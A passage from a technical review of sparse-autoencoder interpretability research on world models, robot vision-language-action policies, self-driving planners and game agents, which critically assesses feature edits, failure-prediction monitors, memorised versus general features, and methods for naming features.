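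Adding connections worked better than removing them. All the removals failed in Stan, but the researchers had to start with mazes that contained an extra connection, which made the text longer than any Stan had trained on. Stan can't solve such mazes even without an edit, so the evidence for a real asymmetry comes from Terry. The researchers suggest that the network relies more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Alternatively, later layers may still read the two squares directly from the text, so that zeroing the feature removes only one copy of the information.

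Stan fails on long texts, but when an edit adds connections to the maze, bringing the total above what Stan can handle as text, it sometimes still finds the right path. The limit seems to come from how Stan processes positions in the text, not from how many connections its map can hold.

### World models that are sparse from the start

Instead of fitting a dictionary afterwards, researchers can train the world model's own state to be sparse. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) do this in *LpWM*, a joint-embedding model that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Its loss is

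L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ + λR(zₜ₊₁).

The first term of the loss is the prediction error. The second pushes the embeddings towards a chosen distribution in which many entries are exactly zero and the rest are positive. It also prevents the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding. The loss includes no reward. To act, a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is close to that of a goal image.

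Kuang and colleagues start from an extreme case in which all possible states are divided into small cells and each cell has its own entry, so only one entry is ever active. Each action then moves the activity from one entry to another. A matrix can do this, so the prediction becomes linear however complicated the real motion is. But this approach can require a very large number of cells. With N cells in d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. LpWM is a compromise in which many entries are active at once.

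They tested whether this makes prediction easier on PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The comparison model, LeWM, has the same encoder but dense embeddings.

| Predictor | Parameters at the smallest width | Gain in planning success from sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one frame | 0.30 million | none; both models fail |
| Linear, three frames | 0.59 million | 11–23 points |
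| Linear plus one nonlinear layer | 0.74 million | 24–57 points |
| The same, with weights that depend on the state | 0.81 million | 36–45 points |
| One-block transformer | 5.6 million | about equal |
| Six-block transformer | 25.8 million | about equal |

Sparse embeddings help when the predictor is too simple to work well with dense embeddings but can still work well with sparse ones. In an easier navigation task, a linear predictor succeeded nearly every time with either kind.

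The embeddings also have some interpretable structure. Kuang and colleagues built a flat world divided into zones, each with a different force acting on the agent. They measured the overlap between the sets of active entries at 400 positions, dividing the number of entries two positions share by the number active at either. The overlap was high within a zone and dropped sharply at its border, even when the images didn't show the zones. In that case, the model must have learned the borders from how the agent moves. A linear probe given only which entries were active identified the zone with 94 to 99% accuracy, while the strengths of the entries were better for predicting the exact position.

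In the version with four zones and random goals, planning success was 84.7% for LpWM and 65.3% for LeWM. With nine zones the rates were closer, at 58.7% and 50.0%, and with goals taken from the evaluation data both models succeeded almost every time. These comparisons don't test what a single entry means, because they change the whole model instead of editing individual entries.

LpWM's embeddings are also much less sparse than the output of a typical SAE. Between 28% and 63% of their entries were active on PushT, compared with 30 of 16,384 (about 0.2%) in the dictionaries for BT4. A person reading an embedding of 384 numbers might have to interpret more than a hundred active entries together.

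The active set doesn't always track the concept researchers want, either. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, changes in the active set mostly tracked the arm's motion (a correlation of 0.87) and hardly tracked contact with the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that favours similar active sets in neighbouring frames. The correlation with contact rose to 0.61, the correlation with arm motion fell to 0.40, and planning success did not change. This structure did not come from sparsity alone, because the researchers had to decide that slower changes were more interesting.

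Ordinary dictionaries have a related problem with video, where their features flicker from frame to frame. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted top-k SAEs with 6,144 entries to networks that encode video clips but don't predict the effects of actions. The correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and the next averaged 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original activations. A small change in the image can push one feature out of the top k and let another in. A loss that rewards consistency between frames can restore the correlation, but it makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Flickering matters a great deal for imagined rollouts, because it's hard to follow the effect of editing a feature that flickers even without the edit.

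### What probes can already read

Zhang's study shows how much one can learn from a world model without a dictionary. It covers IRIS and DIAMOND. DIAMOND generates each new frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, then trained linear probes to predict object positions, using the true positions from the Atari's memory. The table gives the variance explained for Breakout at the best layer.

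| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score reveal little about the world models, because a probe can read both directly from the pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, but IRIS's image encoder alone reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In Pong, both models represent the ball more clearly, with values of at least 0.95.

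Zhang also shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but doesn't compare them with random directions, and a large enough shift in almost any direction should change the output. Zhang also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. By the standard for imagined rollouts, it is therefore still unclear whether the model uses these directions.

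Zhang didn't fit a dictionary to either model, and there seems to be no published one. A dictionary might only split the ball's position into many ranges, as SAEs did with curve orientations. It could be more useful for finding things Zhang had no label for, such as the pattern of bricks still standing in Breakout, or whether the ball is about to break through to the space above them.

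## What have they found in policies that act from camera images?

Like an Atari agent, a robot that acts from camera images has to find objects in pixels, but it also has to follow instructions and move through continuous space. Most dictionary studies of such robots examine VLAs, and one applies the method to self-driving cars.

### From image patches to movements

A VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. An image encoder turns patches of the camera image into tokens, and a transformer combines these with the instruction tokens. Engineers then train the model further on recorded demonstrations to predict the movements a person made with the robot.

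VLAs differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and picks each token from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks its next word. In π0.5, the backbone, a vision-language model called PaliGemma, reads the images and the instruction. A smaller transformer, the action expert, draws on the backbone at every layer and produces 50 future movements at once, starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps.

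Researchers can fit a dictionary to the activations after any layer and at any kind of token. OpenVLA has one transformer, whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token. In π0.5, they can choose between the backbone, with 2,048 numbers per token, and the expert, with 1,024.

The backbone began as a language model, so it already has a vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* projects activations onto that vocabulary, finds directions for how fast and which way the robot moves, and steers two VLAs along them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, linked 40% of the neurons in the last layer of π0.5's backbone to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", compared with 26% in the first layer. The expert outputs movements, so its features don't map to words in this way.

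Some related work uses alternatives to one-dimensional dictionary features. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues steer along ordinary dense directions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature several dimensions.

### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

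In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 attempts at each of 40 simulated LIBERO tasks and fitted dictionaries to every token separately. An average of 64 features are active per token. They then let the robot act with a layer's activations replaced by the dictionary's reconstructions.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
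|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.963–0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 expert, four layers | 0.959–0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

When a reconstruction that explains 99.9% of the variance replaces the activations in OpenVLA's layer 16, the robot never succeeds. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the policy choosing each of its seven action tokens from 256 possible values. A small error can make it choose a different value, and the errors build up across the tokens and from step to step. Failed attempts usually end with the arm barely moving. The camera image then stays the same, so the policy keeps making the same choice.

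Grant and colleagues saw the same failure in OpenVLA. In OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers, success fell only from 95% to 80% on average across the 32 layers. That supports the explanation, but the variance figure may also be misleading. Only about 1,000 (3.1%) of the 32,768 entries in the dictionary for layer 16 are ever active. A few large components may account for most of the variance at that layer, and the dictionary may miss smaller ones that control the arm.

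### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues wanted to find features that matter for behaviour without inspecting thousands by hand. Their method defines events from the robot's motion alone, so the dictionary can't influence what counts as an event.

For each attempt, a program finds the fewest points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. These keyframes, about four to seven per attempt, tend to fall where the arm changes what it is doing. The program then groups keyframes from the same task that have similar camera images, robot positions and timing. It counts a group as an event if the group appears in at least half of the attempts. If an object slips from the gripper without changing the arm's path, the program records no keyframe for the slip, so the method misses it.

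The program then scores every live feature by comparing its strength over time, in a window around each keyframe, with three shapes: a short pulse, a step up and a step down. It first subtracts the feature's average strength in that window, so the score depends on whether the feature changes at the right moment rather than on how strong it is overall.

Finally, the researchers edit one feature at a time while the robot acts. If x is the original activation, f the feature strengths and f′ the edited strengths, the network receives

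x′ = x + Df′ − Df.

Multiplying feature i by α adds (α − 1)fᵢdᵢ to the activation, where fᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature. The edit leaves in place everything the dictionary did not reconstruct, which matters a great deal in OpenVLA.

The table shows success rates after removing one feature at a time. Each rate is an average over the five top-ranked features for OpenVLA or the top three for π0.5. For comparison, the researchers also removed features that were strong near events, features that were strong throughout the task, and random live features.

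| Policy and layer | No edit | Change at events | Strong near events | Strong throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

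Random features are a weak control here for the same reason as in the Maia-2 study. Features that are strong throughout the task are a better control. Removing one of them from OpenVLA lowers performance by only 4.5 points, compared with 19.2 for a feature that changes at events, so selecting features by timing seems to find something that selecting by strength alone misses. Nearly all of the drop comes from three features.

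The method works less well on π0.5, where no single feature matters much in the backbone and almost any strong feature is essential in the expert, whether or not it follows events. A fall in success also does not show what a feature represents, since a robot can fail for many reasons. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the OpenVLA events, but it did not describe the features themselves.

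Strengthening features had more specific effects. In π0.5's expert, multiplying feature 846 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 20 trials. Strengthening feature 948, which came from the random group, raised the bowl by 6.1 cm in another task, with 30 successes out of 30, so the event ranking wasn't needed to find that feature.

The researchers also tested a physical robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the expert's last layer moved the gripper further from the correct chips, but the researchers couldn't reliably control which colour it approached.

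### Edits in five VLAs

Grant and colleagues covered more models: five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. They fitted over 520 dictionaries to the VLAs and ran more than 420,000 episodes in total.

To match features to concepts, they compared each feature's strength in tasks that involve a concept with its strength in tasks that don't, and favoured features that were often active. This gave 79 concepts for motions, objects and spatial relations. In π0.5's expert, the top feature for "open" perfectly separated the two LIBERO-10 tasks that involve opening from the other eight. The top feature for "interact" did the same for the only task with that label. But a dictionary with thousands of features will contain a match for almost any division of ten tasks, and a feature that merely identified one task, rather than the concept,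 would pass the "interact" test.

The table shows how well each policy worked with reconstructed activations and how often removing a single concept feature had no effect on a task. "Averaged" means the dictionary reconstructed the average of all the action tokens, and the researchers wrote that reconstruction back to each token.

| Policy | Normal success | Separate tokens | Averaged | Removals with no effect |
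|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 82% |
| SmolVLA, expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 28% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 59% |

π0.5 needs different information at different action tokens, so averaging ruins it. In OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse seems to come from how the researchers wrote the reconstruction back, because it disappears when they keep the part of the activation that the dictionary missed.

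Grant and colleagues think that many removals have no effect because several features carry the same concept. But in most layers of π0.5's expert and GR00T's action layers, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 points or more. This agrees with the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw in π0.5's expert.

The features that match concepts aren't always the ones a policy depends on. On LIBERO's object tasks, removing concept features from π0.5 left its success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen because they tracked the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

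Features in the backbone had a clearer effect on which task the robot chose. When the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Adding a direction built from 32 dictionary features raised the number from 12 to 64. Adding the corresponding dense direction at the same layer instead raised it to 74.

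### Predicting failure

If a policy's features change before the robot fails, they could provide a warning and perhaps an explanation. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* tested this on its 500 OpenVLA runs, 51.6% of which succeeded, and held out 95 of them. At each step, a simple classifier predicted the final outcome from each feature's average strength over the last 40 steps.

The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 0.5, and the classifier scored 0.81 with the dictionary features and 0.80 with the original activations. Both versions also beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome at that step.

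A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To find when recovery becomes unlikely, the researchers restored saved simulator states and ran the policy several times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which no more than about 10% of these runs succeed. Before this point, AUROC was 0.71 for the features and 0.65 for the original activations, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.62–0.79 and 0.57–0.74). A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm went off in 14% of successful runs but caught only 33% of failures in time.

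The classifier may get part of this accuracy by recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put away a book but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A classifier that recognised the moka pots could predict failure from the first frame, whereas the baseline has no access to the task. The dictionary also describes activations from the earliest layer, averaged over the image patches, where the appearance of the scene should be easy to detect.

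Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that detects failures after they have begun. It uses only features that have passed a naming test and tracks how long each has been active and how often it switches on and off. The table compares its AUROC with that of a monitor that uses the full activations.

| Policy and tasks | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
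| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The OpenVLA tests draw on three groups of ten tasks, each with 20 starting positions. The physical tests are much smaller, with 19 attempts at the stove task, and the results for both physical tasks could be due to chance. In simulation, the features lose little of the information in the full activations, and on π0.5 the named monitor raised its alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. An alarm based on time alone came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, so the named monitor isn't just reacting to attempts that run too long.

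The named features also help explain an alarm. The monitor's score is a weighted sum, so the researchers can calculate how much each concept contributed. In one failure, the policy represented closing the gripper but never represented a grasp. A language model turns a record of these concepts into a short diagnosis, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as many as a fixed rule using the same record.

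None of this shows that the features cause failures. In the 500-run study, 29 of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was strongest failed. But the feature is strong when the arm has stalled near its target, so it may only indicate that the robot is stuck. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise sorts features by whether they are more active in successes or in one kind of failure, which shows only an association.

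Ahmed and colleagues did test whether features cause movements. Fixing a named feature at a high value in OpenVLA moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. They didn't use these edits to try to prevent a failure. One could test this by starting from the saved simulator states, suppressing feature 480 as soon as it rises, and checking whether more of the continuations succeed.

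### Self-driving cars

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied dictionaries to GTRS and iPad, two networks that choose a car's path from camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left". Both networks score a set of possible paths and pick the best. They are trained on recorded drives and on scores for paths the driver didn't take, which Motzkus and Bernhard relate to offline reinforcement learning. The dictionaries describe the layer just before the scores, which has one vector for each possible path.

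They tried several kinds of dictionary, including a nested one called a Matryoshka SAE. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each contained in the next:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖².

Here x̂₁ uses only the first few features, x̂₂ uses those and some more, and x̂ uses them all. The first features have to give a rough description on their own, which should make them general, while later ones can add detail.

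However, Motzkus and Bernhard preferred an ordinary top-k dictionary. With 256 entries, it had no dead features, compared with 23.8% for the nested one. Its features also tracked the car's speed, acceleration and command more closely, with an average best correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.62. But 64 of the 256 features are active for every path, and the researchers were looking for a layer of about 256 numbers. If the layer they used has that width, the dictionary has no more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can't undo superposition.

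The researchers grouped similar features and looked at the images that activated them most strongly. They found groups for intersections and lane markings, straight roads, and following other vehicles. Several features respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another feature responds to yellow road markings at left turns. One of the "car ahead" features also affects the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights in the training data.

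They then removed features 59, 71 and 177 from GTRS. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows how an independent scoring program rated the chosen paths; higher numbers are better.

| Measure | Dictionary in place | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
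| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |

The planned paths became more cautious and kept to the lane more often, but they made less progress. The overall score also exceeded the 0.524 that the original network scored without a dictionary. This is a useful change in behaviour, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what concept feature 177 represents, and they don't compare the result with removing three other strong features. Any change that made the car advance less might improve these scores.

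### General features and memorised episodes

Robot demonstrations are few and repetitive compared with language data, so a feature that seems to represent grasping may only represent one recorded grasp. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many features are general and how many are memorised. They call a feature general if it responds to the same sort of event in many different episodes, and memorised if it is specific to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task.

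They calculated four numbers for each feature from the training demonstrations. Coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. Onsets are how many times it switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active. The other two are its average peak strength and the share of an episode that each period of activity lasts. (*Beyond Task Success* later used the same four among its seven measurements.) From 30 features labelled by hand, they fitted a classifier for each dataset. For LIBERO it is

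P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × duration),

where σ turns any number into a probability.

| Policy | Demonstrations | Features | Classified as memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, goal tasks | 9,389 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, backbone | LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, backbone | DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |

DROID has 1,545 different tasks and LIBERO has 130, and Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied demonstrations produce more general features. This is plausible and resembles the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun, but some of the difference in the table may come from the classifiers, which use a different formula for each dataset. For example, if a feature switches on in half of all episodes, once in each, with a peak of 1 and a duration of a tenth of the episode, the LIBERO formula gives it a 28% chance of being general and the DROID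 formula gives it 60%.

The percentages also depend on what counts as memorised. A feature that recognises moka pots anywhere would have low coverage if few tasks include one, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier mislabels some features for this reason. Memorised features can also be easy to interpret. The researchers could make sense of 95 of 120 randomly chosen features by hand, a far larger share than the classifier labelled general.

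The general features the researchers did find are convincing. Feature 1129 in π0.5 switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 128 is active when the gripper is above its target. In three tasks, adding this feature's direction throughout an episode made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries something. Adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, also in three tasks. But they report that many other features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects.

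Swann and colleagues found a high share of memorised features, which Ahmed and colleagues partly blame on averaging tokens. Grant and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. In the first 13 layers of π0.5's backbone, reconstructions of averaged tokens reduced success on LIBERO's object tasks to zero. Swann and colleagues' main examples come from layer 5, so an average there leaves out information the policy needs. But this doesn't show that separate tokens would have produced more general features.

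Ahmed and colleagues' test is stricter than a count of episodes. For OpenVLA, they chose names for features using nine tasks and 12 of the 20 starting positions. Each name had to be correct at least 90% of the time on the other eight positions and on a tenth task they had not used. Some dictionary features got names that passed, but individual neurons, random directions and a dictionary for an untrained network got none. This is the best evidence that VLAs have features that hold across tasks, but it doesn't contradict Swann and colleagues' percentages. The list of possible names contains only general concepts, such as "gripper closing next", so a feature for one memorised kitchen scene couldn't get a name. The test therefore doesn't show how common such features are.

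Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that removing event features harmed other tasks in the same group about as much as the targeted task, which suggests that these tasks rely on the same features. The failures in which feature 480 was strongest came from four tasks, though all its published descriptions involve a moka pot. Grant and colleagues tested a whole dictionary in a new setting. In X-VLA's first layer, a dictionary fitted on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance on LIBERO but only 34% with a different robot. By the middle of the network, it explained none of the variance with that robot.

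Motzkus and Bernhard checked for memorisation by training a classifier to identify the original recording from the features. If the classifier did better than chance, they subtracted up to 0.2 from the dictionary's score. The dictionary they chose scored 0.91 out of 1, so the classifier could still have beaten chance by up to 45 percentage points. The dictionary's features could therefore contain a good deal of information about particular drives.

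A feature that holds across episodes may still not represent the object it seems to. If the bowl always stands in roughly the same place, features for "bowl" and for "the place where the bowl stands" are active on the same frames, like the key and the door in the worked example. Grant and colleagues tested this with whole activations instead of dictionary features. They recorded activations from the last two layers of π0.5's expert during one task and copied them into the network while the robot faced another task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements matched the recorded task better than the current one.

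On a physical robot, they also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on whatever was there, or on nothing. Without them, it went to the object's new position. The copied activations therefore specified a location to reach rather than an object to pick up. A dictionary feature from these layers labeled "grasping the bowl" would need the same test, with the bowl moved, before one could say that it represents the bowl.

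## How does a feature get a name when the agent has no words?

The dictionary supplies only numbered features, so a label such as "grasping the bowl" comes from a researcher. Researchers use several naming methods, which can give the same feature different names.

### One feature, several names

In a hypothetical game, an agent walks through generated corridors, collects a key and leaves through a door. Most side passages are in the last third of a level, and the key is usually in one that opens on the left. A dictionary fitted to this agent contains a feature, number 212, that is active on 1,000 recorded frames. Its strength is about 8 on 200 of them and about 2 on the other 800.

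| What is true of the frame | 200 strong frames | 800 weak frames | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key is within two squares | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| The agent turns left within three steps | 180 | 360 | 540 |
| The agent is in the last third of the level | 190 | 660 | 850 |
| There is an opening on the agent's left | 198 | 752 | 950 |

The most common approach is to look at the frames where a feature is strongest, which requires only the recordings. Nearly all of feature 212's strongest frames show a key, so a researcher would probably call it "near a key". This name fits 95% of the strong frames but only 5% of the weak ones. The weak frames aren't negligible, since 800 frames at strength 2 add up to as much activity as 200 at strength 8. Looking at frames from the whole range of strengths would reveal the problem but might not explain the weak frames, because an encoder can also switch a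 feature on slightly when the feature's direction overlaps with another's.

A name can also come from a feature's effect on the agent's actions. This requires access to the network and works best near the output, where a feature's effect on each action is proportional to its strength, as in the Ms. Pac-Man networks. If removing feature 212 made a left turn much less likely, its name would be "about to turn left", even though the agent turns left on only 54% of the frames where the feature is active, because other features can outweigh it. Many different concepts can also favour the same action. For example, a key on the left and an enemy on the right are both reasons to go left. Some features, like the one for losing the last life in Ms. Pac-Man, hardly affect play.

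If the simulator records its own state, a program can look for a rule that matches the feature, as Lin and colleagues did with 21 features of the chess network BT4. Someone has to write the list of candidate rules first. If the list includes the distance to the key, the number of enemies and the position in the level, the best match is "late in the level", which fits 85% of the frames where the feature is active. "An opening on the left" would fit 95%, but it isn't on the list, and the researcher couldn't tell from the result that a better rule was missing. If the list is very long, though, some rules will match by chance.

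Another approach is to compare the feature's timing with recorded events, as Jin and colleagues did with robots. Feature 212 often rises shortly before the agent picks up a key, which suggests the name "about to collect a key". But the agent also enters a side passage and changes direction around then, and we can't tell from timing alone which of these the feature represents.

Researchers can also group features that have similar directions or tend to be active together. If the features most similar to feature 212 respond to openings on the right and straight ahead, the group might be called "junctions". This name is closer to the best description than the other names are, but it doesn't specify which side the opening is on. Grouping can also mislead when features are active together only because of how the game builds its levels.

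Finally, a language or vision-language model can write a caption. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does something similar for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It fits an SAE without labels, then names the features by comparing them with CLIP's representations of a large vocabulary. This works because CLIP represents images and words in the same space. A game agent has no such space, so a separate model has to caption the frames, and the caption describes what that model detects in them rather than what the agent represents. For the strongest frames of feature 212, the caption would probably mention the key, because a key is easier to recognise than a gap in a wall.

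Each of these names is at least partly true. It is hard to choose between them because the key, the left turn and the end of the level usually occur together. A set of levels with the key on the right near the start would separate the three.

The same kind of confusion has appeared with a real agent. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained agents on games with generated levels, including a platform game called Ninja. They used a module trained alongside the agent, rather than an SAE, to sort its internal states into eight clusters, and then described each cluster in words. They described cluster 7 in Ninja as the agent moving towards the right edge and touching the mushroom, which is the goal.

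Zhang and colleagues had 15 people watch clips from two of three games each and rate how well the descriptions fitted. The average rating for Ninja was 4.20 out of 5. But when they looked at individual episodes, they found that cluster 7 depended on the wall at the right edge, not on the mushroom. In one episode the wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while its state stayed in cluster 7. A description that wrongly names the mushroom can still get high ratings, because the wall and the mushroom usually appear together and the description therefore fits most clips.

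### Automated naming in Diplomacy

Naming is easiest to automate when the inputs are text. In the basic procedure Peng and colleagues describe, a language model compares texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and describes what the first group has in common. To check the description, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the concept, and researchers measure how well these marks agree with the feature's strength on each text.

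In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied automated naming to an agent that plays Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. The agent is Qwen3, a language model that they trained further by reinforcement learning. They gave the transcripts of its games to a different language model, Google's Gemma 3, and used a ready-made SAE for Gemma with about 262,000 features instead of fitting a dictionary to the agent. The features therefore describe how Gemma represents the agent's writing, and they may not correspond to anything in the agent's own activations.

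The researchers looked for features that became stronger or weaker over 25 rounds of training. A language model described each candidate and rated from 1 to 5 how much it revealed about the agent's behaviour, and the researchers dropped those scoring below 3. A language model then grouped the remaining features by theme and wrote a hypothesis for each group. For example, four features, including one for "empire" and one for "royal titles", led to the hypothesis that the agent increasingly played the part of an emperor.

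Yan and colleagues compared the grouped hypotheses with those from single features and with those a language model wrote from game summaries, without a dictionary. Three experts who had helped build the training environment judged 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. In a separate test, three language models saw two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was later. The last column shows the share of hypotheses that significantly improved the models' guesses.

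| Source of the hypothesis | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it clear | Improved the models' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% |
| Summaries of games | 90% | 86% | 21% |

Grouping clearly helped. The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries most, but these were the least useful for guessing. That may be partly because the test used extracts of 250 tokens, where a strategy that develops over a whole game is harder to recognise than a royal title.

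The choice of extracts also made the test easier. If a behaviour was supposed to increase, the late extract came from a passage that showed it, while the early one was random. A model told that imperial language increases could simply pick the extract that mentioned the emperor. Yan and colleagues report that choosing both extracts at random reduced the average gain for features only from 8 to 7 percentage points. But the grouped hypotheses they highlight had much larger gains, of 34 to 53 points, and it's unclear how much those would fall with random extracts.

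People found the task much harder. In a second study, 32 volunteers tried to pick the later extract, with and without a hypothesis. Without one, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from the dictionary raised accuracy and five lowered it, while only one of the six from summaries raised it. With the hypothesis that the agent increasingly claimed territory as its own, the volunteers were always right. With the hypothesis that it increasingly used foreign languages, they were right only 20% of the time, although the same idea had improved the language models' guesses by 34 points. Some of the pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language, so even an accurate name couldn't help with those.

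The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. The study collected 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, about 15 each, and only about half of those, or about eight per hypothesis, were given with the hypothesis shown. Someone guessing on eight questions gets at least six right about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger that the experts' opinion of a hypothesis was a poor guide to whether it helped anyone.

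Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They added ten behaviours to the instructions of the original Qwen3 model, which had no Diplomacy training, and had it play France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. The reported significance test (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) fits 20 games with the instructions and 20 without, but the paper describes ten of each. With ten games each, the same averages and spreads give a t of about 2.06 and a p-value slightly above 0.05.

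Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the names were accurate. The instructions also included three example messages or diary entries for each behaviour, which could have helped on their own. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on fighting Germany and a willingness to take risks, match hypotheses from the summaries rather than from the dictionary. The researchers also didn't compare the instructions with ten other pieces of sensible advice.

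### What a board or a video frame leaves out

In Diplomacy, the evidence for naming a feature is already text. Passages about empires contain the word "empire", which a language model can use in its description of the feature. For an agent that sees a board or a video frame, somebody has to describe the input in words first, and the description can omit what the feature represents.

Captions mostly list visible objects, but many useful concepts in games are relations, such as "this square is defended" or "the agent can reach the ladder before the enemy does". Every piece or enemy involved may be visible, but identifying the relation requires the rules, so a caption model that hasn't learned them will miss it.

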